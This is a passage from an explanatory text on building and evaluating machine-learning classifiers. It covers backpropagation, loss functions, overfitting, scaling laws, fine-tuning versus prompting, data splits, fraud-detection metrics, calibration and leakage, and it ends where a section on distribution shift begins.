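In a deep network, the output of one layer is the input to the next, so a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through everything after it. Backpropagation computes all the slopes by working backwards from the loss. A network with two layers and one weight in each, which turns its score $s$ into a probability $p$ as before, is enough to show how:

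$$h = \max(0,\, w_1 x), \qquad s = w_2 h$$

The $\max$ matters because without it the two weights would act as a single weight, $w_1 w_2$, and the extra layer would add nothing. Let $x = 2$, $y = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$. Going forward, $h = 2$, $s = 1$, $p = 0.731$ and the loss is 0.313. Going backward:

1. The slope with respect to the score $s$ is $p - y = -0.269$.
2. The slope for $w_2$ is that number times $h$, or −0.538.
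3. The slope for $h$ is −0.269 times $w_2$, or −0.134.
4. The slope for $w_1$ is −0.134 times $x$, or −0.269.

A step of 0.1 on both weights raises the prediction to 0.757 and lowers the loss to 0.278.

Each layer needs only the slope at its own output, which the layer after it has already computed. One backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as a few predictions, however many weights the network has. Changing each weight separately and measuring the effect on the loss would take 60 million predictions per step for AlexNet, the image network described earlier.

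The repeated multiplication can also shrink the slope so much that the early layers hardly learn. If each of twenty layers halves the slope, the slope at the first layer is about a millionth of the slope at the last. Many deep networks therefore have shortcuts that add a layer's input directly to its output, so the slope can reach the early layers without the repeated multiplication.

### Batches and epochs

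Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would be slow, so the algorithm averages the slopes for a small random group of examples, called a batch. With 10,000 emails and batches of 64, one pass through the training set, called an epoch, takes 157 steps. Training usually runs for several epochs. A gradient from 64 emails has about 12 times as much random error as one from all 10,000, but it takes less than a hundredth as much computation, so training usually progresses faster with many approximate steps than with a few exact ones.

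### Loss formulas, and why cross-entropy gives probabilities

For regression, the usual loss is the mean squared error. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

For classification, the usual loss is the cross-entropy. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to category $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others,

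$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{ik}\log p_{ik}$$

The spam filter's logistic loss is the case with two categories.

The labels are only ones and zeros, yet a model that minimises cross-entropy learns probabilities between them. Suppose a website shows the same ad 100 times in circumstances that the model cannot tell apart, and gets 3 clicks. The model has to give one prediction $q$ for all of them, so its average loss is

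$$L(q) = -0.03\log q - 0.97\log(1-q)$$

The slope of the loss is $-0.03/q + 0.97/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.03$. The loss there is 0.135, compared with 0.148 at $q = 0.01$ and 0.171 at $q = 0.10$. The best prediction is therefore the click rate itself, which is the number an ad auction needs.

Other losses can give a different answer. The average absolute difference between prediction and label is $0.03 + 0.94q$, which is lowest at $q = 0$, so a model trained on it would predict that nobody clicks. Squared error does lead to 0.03, but it corrects confident mistakes slowly. If the model gives a spam email a 0.01 probability of being spam, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.99 with cross-entropy and only −0.02 with squared error.

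A loss is a proper scoring rule if predicting the true probability minimises it on average. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of models on 142 tables of data, scores tasks with several categories using cross-entropy because it is a proper scoring rule. It also found that adjusting the probabilities after training improved most models' scores, so a proper loss does not guarantee accurate probabilities. A common cause of inaccurate probabilities is that the model has learned its training examples too closely.

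### Overfitting and the validation set

Suppose the 100 ad showings went to 100 different users, and the model also receives each user's identifier. It can now give the three users who clicked a probability of 0.999 and everyone else 0.001, for a training loss of 0.001. If every user has a 3% chance of clicking each time, the loss on the next showing to the same users will average about 0.40, three times the loss from predicting 0.03 for everyone. Learning chance patterns in the training set is called overfitting.

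The training loss cannot show overfitting, so builders set aside a validation set, a group of labelled examples they use to compare versions of the model but never to compute gradients. They keep a separate test set because the version with the best validation score may have scored well partly by chance. For example, if 20 models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will typically score nearly 92% on 1,000 validation examples, but it will still be 90% accurate on new cases.

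In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) used a validation set to choose when to stop training. He saved a copy of each model after every epoch, up to four, and the first copy usually had the best validation score. He also penalised any gap between training and validation scores, so a copy with 99% on training data and 95% on validation data would rank below one with 95% and 94%. That rule is debatable because it can reject the copy that predicts new cases better.

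The main remedies for overfitting are:

- **More labels.** Accidents that hold for 100 users rarely hold for a million.
- **Early stopping.** Training ends when the validation loss stops improving.
- **A penalty on large weights.** The training loss becomes $L + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. A weight for a user who appears once lowers $L$ very little, so the penalty keeps it near zero.
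- **Dropout.** At each step, the algorithm sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, so the network cannot depend on any single combination of them.
- **Data augmentation.** Builders add altered copies of the training examples, such as tilted photographs, and keep the labels.
- **Averaging several models.** Their accidental errors partly cancel.

Augmentation, which adds altered copies of labelled examples, works only if the labels stay true. A mirrored X-ray of a collapsed left lung can still be labelled "collapsed lung", but not "collapsed left lung". *Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency* (2026) found that adding such copies has the same effect as collecting a constant multiple of the original data, but does not make the error fall faster as real labels accumulate.

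When labels are scarce, a single validation set leaves fewer for training and gives a noisy comparison between models. Cross-validation splits the training data into, say, eight parts and trains eight models, each on seven parts and checked on the remaining one. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions of the eight models and found that using a single validation set instead made every model look much worse than it could be.

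Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, describe a typical full procedure for training a model to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. They used cross-entropy loss, batches of 64, a starting step size of 0.00002 and dropout of 10%, and varied the images' rotation, brightness and cropping. They stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for four epochs, and tested the version with the lowest validation loss. They repeated each experiment ten times to see how much the results varied by chance.

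### How error falls with more labels

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger shares of several data sets, roughly doubling the amount each time and choosing the best network size at each stage. Over a wide range, error followed a power law in the number of examples $m$:

$$\mathrm{error}(m) \approx \alpha\, m^{-\beta}$$

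With an exponent $\beta$ of 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-0.3} \approx 0.81$, a cut of about 19%. Halving the error takes $2^{1/0.3}$, or about ten times the data. Measured exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, so the amount of data needed for the same improvement varies widely.

| Task | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
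| Image classification | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times as much |

Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. The power law did not hold for very small data sets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten with enough data, because mislabelled examples and real randomness limit how far the error can fall, but their large data sets had not reached that point.

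Business data often reach a floor much sooner. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students train standard models on growing shares of 18 public tables, covering problems such as loan default and customer loss. He fitted $\mathrm{error}(N) = aN^{-b} + c$, where $c$ is the floor and the error in classification is 1 minus the AUC, the ranking measure described earlier. For predicting who has a high income, with a method called boosted trees, his fit is

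$$\mathrm{error}(N) = 2.669\,N^{-0.679} + 0.079$$

This curve reaches an error of 0.15 with about 210 labelled people and 0.10 with about 1,260, but can never go below 0.079. On the customer-loss table, the same method would need about 16,500 rows to reach 0.15, more than twice as many as the table has. Ding kept each model's settings fixed, so careful tuning might lower some of these minimum errors. Otherwise the builder needs better inputs, since more rows of the same kind will not lower them.

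Pretraining can lower the error floor and reduce the number of labels needed to get near it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports on small classifiers that take a language model's internal values as inputs. With a million training labels, their error fell from 0.18 when the language model had 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 when it had 72 billion. Each fourfold increase in the language model's size also roughly halved the number of labels needed to get halfway from the error of random guessing to the floor.

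### Four ways to build a model

A builder with some labels, or none yet, has four main options.

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | Strong on tables of records, quick to train, very cheap to run | Cannot use raw images, sound or text directly |
| A network trained from scratch | Suits very large data sets and inputs that no pretrained model covers | Needs the most labels and engineering |
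| A fine-tuned pretrained model | High accuracy on text and images from hundreds or thousands of labels | Someone has to train it, host it and keep it up to date |
| A prompted language model | No training labels, and works the same day | Misses rules that nobody wrote down, and the provider may change the model |

A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, and boosting adds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Suppose three deliveries took 10, 20 and 60 minutes. The first prediction is the average, 30, which leaves errors of −20, −10 and +30. A small tree splits the deliveries by whether the address is more than five kilometres away, which is true only of the slow delivery. It predicts an error of −15 for the two near addresses and +30 for the far one. Adding half of this correction changes the predictions to 22.5, 22.5 and 45, and the next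 tree is fitted to the remaining errors. For squared error, these errors are proportional to the downhill slope of the loss (its negative gradient), which is why the method is called gradient boosting.

Decision trees suit business tables because columns such as age, income and postcode have different units and often matter only above some threshold. A tree can split a column at any value, and rescaling the column does not change the result.

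Training a network from scratch makes the most sense for a company with a great many labels of its own, like the advertising platforms described earlier.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already turn raw inputs into useful features. A builder can adjust all the weights, or freeze them and train only a new last layer, as Nechaev and colleagues did. They estimated how many positive cases a model would need for an AUC of 0.9, with five negative cases for each positive one. For pulmonary fibrosis, a network pretrained on everyday photographs needed 2,545, and one pretrained on about a million medical images paired with text needed 8. The medical network's advantage was smaller for some other conditions, and for one abnormality of the diaphragm it needed more cases than the photograph network, 8,954 against 1,805. These numbers come from curves fitted to small samples. The task was also easier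 than a hospital's, because the negative images showed a normal organ rather than a different disease.

### Trees and networks on tables of business data

Erickson and colleagues tested 16 models on 51 carefully chosen data sets to check the long-standing advice to use boosted trees for tables and deep networks for everything else. When each model used its single best settings, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost came first. When they combined several versions of each model with different settings, a neural network came first. Combining trees and networks gave the best result of all, so they called the contest between the two a "false dichotomy".

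On tables with up to 10,000 training rows, a pretrained model called TabPFN beat both. The company Prior Labs develops TabPFN and explains how the third version works in *TabPFN-3* (2026). It trained this version only on artificial tables generated by a program. A company using the model supplies its own labelled rows along with the new rows, and the network makes its predictions in one pass without changing its weights. For classification, the final step is a weighted vote of the labelled rows. If the three most relevant rows have weights in the vote of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and labels of 1, 0 and 1, the prediction is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The third version handles a million rows, up from 1,000 in the first.

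*Beyond IID* tested pretrained table models on 142 harder data sets. They were clearly best on 50% of these and level with the best alternative on another 20%. They trailed on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the model must predict for a group, such as a hospital or country, missing from its training rows. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes the unfavourable findings more convincing.

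Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports that the newest version of TabPFN ranks first of 89 entries on TabArena's public leaderboard. It scored 130 Elo points above a leading automated system that tunes and combines many models, and took a fifth of the time. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 130-point lead means winning about two comparisons in three. TabPFN-3.5 also ranks first overall on the benchmark from *Beyond IID*, although tuned neural networks still lead on large tables, grouped data and predictions of later events from earlier ones. Prior Labs attributes part of that gap to table size, since its model matched the best alternatives on grouped and time-ordered tables with up to 100,000 rows.

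Trees remain competitive on some important tables. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree program XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759, where 1 is a perfect score. TabPFN-3 scored higher on small tables about diabetes and heart disease, but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Neither of those papers measures the cost of running a live system, where trees have an advantage because they run on ordinary processors. TabPFN-3's free licence covers only research and internal evaluation. A builder with a business table should therefore try both, which takes a day or so, and choose based on validation results and running costs.

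A language model is a weaker choice for such tables. In *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026), Ding had 126 students describe the rows of the same 18 tables in words and ask two small OpenAI models for predictions. In 86% of the comparisons, a model trained on the labels already available beat the language model, even when the language model used the best of eight prompting methods. Where he could locate the point in the data at which the trained model overtook the language model, it came at a median of about 6% of the training set. Including five worked examples in the prompt helped, but adding more, up to twenty, made little difference.

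Those language models were cheap even by 2025 standards, so a 2026 model should do better. On the income curve, boosted trees would overtake a language model with an error of 0.20 after training on about 95 labelled people, and one with an error of 0.10 after about 1,260, out of more than 45,000 in the table. Only a language model with an error below the trees' floor of 0.079 would stay ahead for good. Language models may also do better on these public tables than on a company's private records, because the public tables could have been in their training text.

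### Fine-tuning and prompting for text

Prompting competes best with supervised learning when the task involves text. Ng estimated in 2023 that a prompt written in minutes or hours can replace six to twelve months of building a supervised system, which explains why many teams now start with a prompt. Whether a prompt is enough depends on accuracy, volume and the kind of labels.

Valdes Gonzalez compared three small pretrained BERT-family models, fine-tuned on all the available labels, with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison used macro-F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and count every category equally.

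| Task | Training labels | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News articles, four topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

The fine-tuned models cost $5 to $33 per million requests to run, and the prompted ones cost $192 to $2,702. This comparison favours fine-tuning, because few companies have 25,000 labels for a new task and both prompted models are now old.

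*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) reports a more recent test using Jev, one of a new class of models that take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each. Šuppa and Kopčan took 46 test sets from recent research papers, replaced each paper's own classifier with Jev and a written question, and gave Jev no labelled examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These included all eight where the published method had not learned from the task's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. Jev also matched or beat the published method on five of the six tasks with two possible answers, but on none of the five with more than 300.

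Shortfalls most often came from labelling rules that the label's name did not reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups as well as for explicit calls to violence. They applied the label to 150 test posts, while Jev, which was given only the label's name, applied it to 85. Training examples reflect such rules even when nobody has written them down.

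Šuppa and Kopčan then measured how much 500 labels, plus a validation set, helped on 13 of the harder tasks. They report what share of the gap between the bare question and the published method each result closed.

| Use of the 500 labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a small pretrained text model | 59% |
| Search for better questions to ask Jev, and learn how to combine the answers | 72% |
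| Fine-tune an open language model with 27 billion parameters | 97% |

If the bare question scored 70 and the published method 90, these would correspond to scores of about 82, 84 and 89. The last method, LoRA, trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the large model's original weights unchanged, which takes much less computation than adjusting all of them. The search for better questions needed no special hardware and cost a median of $1.66.

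When there are very few labels, prompting a model is much more accurate than training one. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested this on tweets and customer complaints with five labels per category. Putting the labelled examples into a prompt gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a simple classifier trained on the same labels and 53.4% for a small fine-tuned network. Most of the advantage came from what the prompted model had already learned, since the examples raised accuracy by only two to four points over a prompt without any.

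A high volume of requests used to be a strong reason to fine-tune. On film reviews, the best fine-tuned model in Valdes Gonzalez's study cost about $33 per million requests, while GPT-4o with a plain prompt cost about $843. If fine-tuning cost $20,000 in labels and staff time, it would pay for itself after about 25 million requests, or 25 days at a million a day but almost seven years at 10,000 a day. Jev has weakened this argument, since its median cost in the tests was about $50 per million items. The two studies used different texts, so the prices are only roughly comparable, but at a saving of at most $45 per million, it would take more than 400 million requests to recover the same $20,000. For many text tasks, the better reason to fine-tune is now the accuracy gained from the last few hundred labels.

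## Testing the model before it is used

A model's score on the test set predicts how it will do in use only if the builders split the data so that the test cases differ from the training cases in the same ways that future cases will.

### Splitting the data to match its use

The simplest method is a random split, which shuffles all the labelled cases and sets aside, say, a fifth of them for testing. It assumes that the cases are independent and come from one unchanging source. Most business records break this assumption because they accumulate over time and many concern the same customer or come from the same site.

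A click model is trained on past days and used to predict clicks on later ones. A random split puts examples from the same days in both the training and test sets, so the model can learn about a new campaign or a holiday before it is tested, which a live model couldn't do. Liu (2026) measured the effect in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, using 40.4 million ad showings over ten days. Liu trained three models on five days, tested them on each of the next four, and compared the results with a random split of all ten days. The random split's AUC was about 0.014 higher than the AUC on the first day after training. When Liu moved the training period one day later, the first-day difference disappeared, but the difference on the third and fourth days was between 0.009 and 0.019. Because the difference varies, builders can't correct a random-split score by subtracting a fixed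 amount.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), random splits raised AUC by 0.023 on average for tables whose contents changed over time, and by almost nothing for the others. The split can also change which model looks best. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared models on eight industrial tables, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. The boosted-tree program XGBoost had a smaller lead over simple neural networks when the test cases came later than the training cases.

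A realistic test also allows for the delay before labels are known. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies*, a chapter of an online textbook on card fraud, trains a model on one week of payments, skips the next week and tests on the third, because a bank does not know straight away which payments its customers will dispute. The one-week gap is a simplification, since some frauds stay hidden for months. The handbook's *Shared functions* also remove cards from the test set once the bank would know that criminals have the details, because the bank can block those cards without a model.

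Splitting by customer matters if the model will serve new customers. Suppose a company has 50 messages from each of 1,000 customers. A random split puts about 40 of each customer's messages in training and 10 in the test, so the model can score well by learning who complains often, which doesn't help with new customers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe the same fault in a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, where images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. If the company will use the model only on existing customers, the model can legitimately use their history, and a split by time is enough.

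A model that will be used at new hospitals or factories needs to be tested at sites that supplied no training data, because models often do worse at a new site. The sample size for this test is the number of sites, not the number of examples. Ten thousand scans from one extra hospital give a precise score for that hospital but very little information about how the model will do at the next one.

Some uses need two kinds of split at once. On the financial records in *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a random split gave scores 0.08 to 0.12 higher, out of a maximum of 1, than a split by both time and group. Splitting by group alone gave scores in between.

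### A fraud model that looks worse than doing nothing

Suppose a bank tests a model on 100,000 card payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. The model flags 400 of the frauds and 2% of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,990 | 2,390 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,510 | 97,610 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The model's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, is 97.9%. A system that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99.5%, because it is right about every honest payment. Accuracy is often misleading in this way in fraud research. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier, 2025) points out that flagging nothing gives 99.8% accuracy on the standard public data set, where 492 of 284,807 payments are fraudulent.

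Two other measures separate the kinds of mistake:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are really fraudulent, here 400 of 2,390, or 16.7%. It ignores missed frauds, so a model that flags a single payment and is right has a precision of 100%.
- **Recall** is the share of frauds that the model flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. It ignores false alarms, so a model that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

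Neither measure includes the cost of missed frauds or reviews. If a missed fraud costs $200 and an analyst can settle any flagged payment for $5, the 100 missed frauds cost $20,000 and the 2,390 reviews cost $11,950. The total is $31,950, compared with $100,000 without the model. The model cuts the cost by about two-thirds, even though it is less accurate than flagging nothing and five of every six of its flags are wrong.

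The same costs determine which payments to review. If a payment has a probability $p$ of being fraudulent, letting it through costs $200p$ dollars on average, and reviewing it costs $5. A review is worthwhile when

$$200\,p > 5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.025$$

At the threshold of 2.5%, 39 of every 40 reviewed payments are honest, and the reviews still pay for themselves.

The general rule comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let $c_{10}$ be the cost of flagging an honest payment, $c_{00}$ of passing an honest one, $c_{01}$ of passing a fraud and $c_{11}$ of flagging a fraud. The threshold is

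$$t = \frac{c_{10}-c_{00}}{(c_{10}-c_{00})+(c_{01}-c_{11})} = \frac{5-0}{(5-0)+(200-5)} = 0.025$$

The formula requires every cost to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that the cost table for a well-known set of German loan data assigned a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, since it lends no money.

If a missed fraud loses the full amount of the payment, the threshold falls as the amount rises, from 25% for a $20 payment to 0.5% for a $1,000 payment. *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial by the software company Probabl, tests decision rules on half of the public card data, with assumed costs that include a €10 loss for refusing an honest customer. Accepting every payment earned about €216,500, and perfect knowledge of which payments were fraudulent would have earned €251,000.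 A simple model that refused payments with a fraud probability above 50% earned €235,200, and the best single threshold, about 3%, raised this to €238,100. Most of the gain therefore came from using a model rather than from adjusting its threshold.

### The ROC curve and its area

Because a bank can change its threshold, builders often want a measure that covers every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of honest cases that the model flags. Each point on the curve represents one threshold. The curve for the bank's model includes a point with a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 80%. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, because the model then catches more frauds and flags more honest payments. The area under the curve is the AUC, the ranking measure used in earlier sections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a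 perfect ranking.

The curve does not show the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among all cases. If 5% of payments were fraudulent instead of 0.5%, the same point on the curve would give a precision of 68% instead of 17%. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening a community for type 1 diabetes, which affects about 0.55% of people. If a test were right for 95% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it, fewer than one in ten of its positive results would be correct.

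AUC also counts thresholds that nobody would use. For example, a threshold with a false positive rate of 30% would mean reviewing about 30,000 of the bank's payments. In the handbook's decision tree experiment, increasing the tree's depth from 20 levels of questions to 50 raised the test AUC from 0.739 to 0.788. But investigators would look at the 100 cards the model ranked riskiest each day, and the share of those with fraud stayed at 24.3%.

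Average precision summarises precision at each level of recall and is more sensitive than AUC to false alarms when the outcome is rare. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a fraud model's AUC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on later transactions, while its average precision fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Part of the drop in average precision occurred because fraud was rarer in the later period, which lowers average precision even if the model ranks transactions equally well. Roth found that the choice of measure changed which model came out ahead on 31% of data sets, so builders should choose the measure before they see the results.

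### Calibration, and why the cost rule needs it

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If a bank halved every predicted fraud probability, the model's AUC would stay the same, but a payment with a true probability of 4% would be scored at 2% and go through without a review. The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 4% of payments predicted at 4% turn out to be fraudulent.

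To check calibration, builders group the test cases by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each group with how often the outcome occurred. The table shows this comparison for the bank's model, with a review threshold of 2.5%.

| Predicted probability | Payments | Average prediction | Frauds | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 95,610 | 0.04% | 40 | 0.04% |
| 1% to 2.5% | 2,000 | 1.5% | 60 | 3.0% |
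| 2.5% to 10% | 1,500 | 5.0% | 75 | 5.0% |
| 10% to 50% | 700 | 24% | 165 | 23.6% |
| Above 50% | 190 | 84% | 160 | 84.2% |

The third and fifth columns match in every row except the second, where fraud is twice as common as the model predicts. The bank lets these 2,000 payments through because their predictions are below 2.5%. Reviewing them would cost $10,000 and catch 60 frauds worth $12,000, which would lower the total cost to $29,950. However, with 60 frauds in 2,000 payments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3% to 3.8%. Reviews lose money below 2.5%, so reviewing such payments may not save money.

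A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each row. Here it is about 0.035 percentage points, which looks excellent, but 96% of payments are in the first row, so the one error that affects decisions barely changes the average. Calibration also doesn't measure whether the model can tell cases apart. A model that gives every payment a probability of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated on these data, but it is useless.

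Probabilities are often wrong because builders changed the mix of training cases. If frauds are rare, they may train on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, and the model then predicts as if half of all payments were fraudulent. If only the base rate differs, from $b$ in training to $b'$ in use, Elkan's correction for a prediction $p$ amounts to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

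With $b = 0.5$ and $b' = 0.005$, a prediction of 50% becomes 0.5%, and the bank's threshold of 2.5% corresponds to an uncorrected prediction of about 84%.

Builders can also fit a correction to recent labelled cases. One method, Platt scaling, fits a small logistic model that turns the original score into a corrected probability. When Liu fitted corrections to data from the six hours before each test day, they made calibration worse in about a third of cases. Using twelve hours greatly reduced the harm. In a simulated ad auction, the corrections changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%, partly because the models were already fairly well calibrated. Testing on a random split also understated the error. The simplest model's calibration error was 0.0051 on the random split, compared with 0.0092 on the day after training.

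### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training or test data contain information the model won't have when it is used. A bank's payment records might include a case number that the fraud team fills in after a complaint. A model given that column would catch nearly every fraud in the test and very few in use, because the column is empty when a payment arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. The main protection is to find out when each value enters the database and to rebuild every record as it stood at the moment of prediction.

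Preparing the data before splitting them can also cause leakage. Hayat and Magnier reviewed research on card fraud and found that many studies balanced the data before splitting them, using a method called SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds between pairs of real ones. After a random split, an artificial fraud in the test set may closely resemble frauds in the training set. When the researchers made this mistake on purpose, a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units reached 99.9% recall and 99.2% precision.

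That precision would be misleading even without the artificial relatives, because half of the test cases were frauds. At the real share of frauds, 0.17%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 paper collected reviews that had found such errors in published research, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest count, from May 2024, is on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which lists 41 reviews that found errors in 648 papers across 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The total depends on which fields somebody has checked, so it doesn't show how common leakage is. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate.

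They also reran studies in which complex models had appeared to predict civil war far better than logistic regression, the kind of model used in the word-weight spam filter. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better.

Some kinds of leakage do much more harm than others. Roth introduced them one at a time into 2,047 tables:

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
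|---|---|
| Rescaling inputs using the test data as well as the training data | At most 0.005 |
| Choosing the best of several model settings by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |

The tables had a median of about 1,900 rows, and the effect of picking the best starting point disappeared by 5,000 rows. Copies of test rows in the training set do the most harm to models that can memorise individual cases. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), the copies inflated the scores of random forests, which average many decision trees, more than those of simpler models. Roth's list leaves out inputs like the fraud team's case number. Their effect has no typical size because one such column can reveal the answer completely.

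### Results by group and by rare case

An average can hide poor performance on one kind of case. The bank's 80% recall might mean that the model caught 380 of 420 frauds on domestic payments (90%) but only 20 of 80 on foreign ones (25%). Builders should report each measure separately for every group that matters, such as region, age, language or type of device, and check calibration in each. These comparisons also need a sound label. Checking the health-care software's cost predictions by race, for example, would have missed the bias described earlier.

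Test sets often contain too few hard cases because someone has removed them. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The study therefore probably overstated how well the model worked.

The number of examples needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If a model catches a share $r$ of $n$ independent cases, the true share is likely to be within about

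$$\pm\, 2\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

of the measured one, in about 95% of samples.

| Labelled cases of that kind | Margin around a measured recall of 80% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points |
| 60 | ±10 points |
| 250 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 6,100 | ±1 point |

About 60 examples of a rare case are enough to find a serious weakness, and about 250 are enough to give a figure that a company can plan with. The bank found 80 foreign frauds in 100,000 payments, so it would need more than 300,000 payments to find 250. Builders can save effort by searching for rare cases to label, as long as they report those results separately or weight them to the cases' real share in any average.

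The formula doesn't work when a model makes no mistakes in testing. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. A model with no errors in 300 cases could still be wrong 1% of the time. Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 test cases without an error, which is why rare but dangerous situations are hard to test.

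Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Among 40 groups, about two will fall outside their margins by chance, so builders should retest any such group on new cases before changing the model.

### From stored data to a live trial

Stored data cannot show what will happen when people act on the predictions. Stored data may also differ from what a live system receives. For example, a database field that is usually filled in an hour late may be missing when the live system makes its prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a common way to detect leakage in products is to deploy the model on a small scale first.

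The safest way to start is shadow running, in which the model receives live payments and records its predictions while the old system still makes every decision. Engineers can check that inputs arrive in time, that the model answers quickly enough and that its predictions match those it makes when the same payments are read from the database. The bank can also count how many payments the model would flag. If it would flag 2,390 a day and the analysts can handle 1,000, the bank has to raise the threshold or hire more people. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) point out that investigators have time to check only a small number of alerts.

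Shadow running cannot provide labels for payments that the old system blocks. It also does not show how customers react to a review, or whether analysts who see hundreds of false alarms start to dismiss the real ones.

A randomised experiment, or A/B test, measures these effects. The bank should randomly assign customers rather than payments, so that each customer encounters only one system. It should choose its main measure in advance, which here is the total cost per payment, including reviews and lost customers. It also has to wait for late disputes before counting missed frauds.

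The size of the trial depends on the difference the bank wants to detect. Suppose the old system misses 150 frauds in 100,000 payments and the new one misses 100. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups of that size by about 16, so a gap of 50 is very unlikely to be chance. If the new system instead misses 140 in 100,000, the bank needs about 2.3 million payments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A small lender may never have enough cases to detect a difference that small.

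A randomised trial can still be biased. If criminals notice that some cards are harder to use, they may move to customers who still have the old model. Fraud then rises in one group as it falls in the other, and the trial overstates what the bank would save by giving everyone the new model. The bank can look for this by introducing the model in some regions before others and checking whether total fraud falls.

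## Keeping the model reliable after it goes live

A trial tests a model on the cases that arrive during a few weeks. The cases keep changing afterwards, but the model's parameters stay the same until someone retrains it. A model can also fail because of flaws that its test cases did not expose, or because its predictions change what people do.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The probability of meeting an input $x$ together with a label $y$ splits into factors in two ways:

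$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

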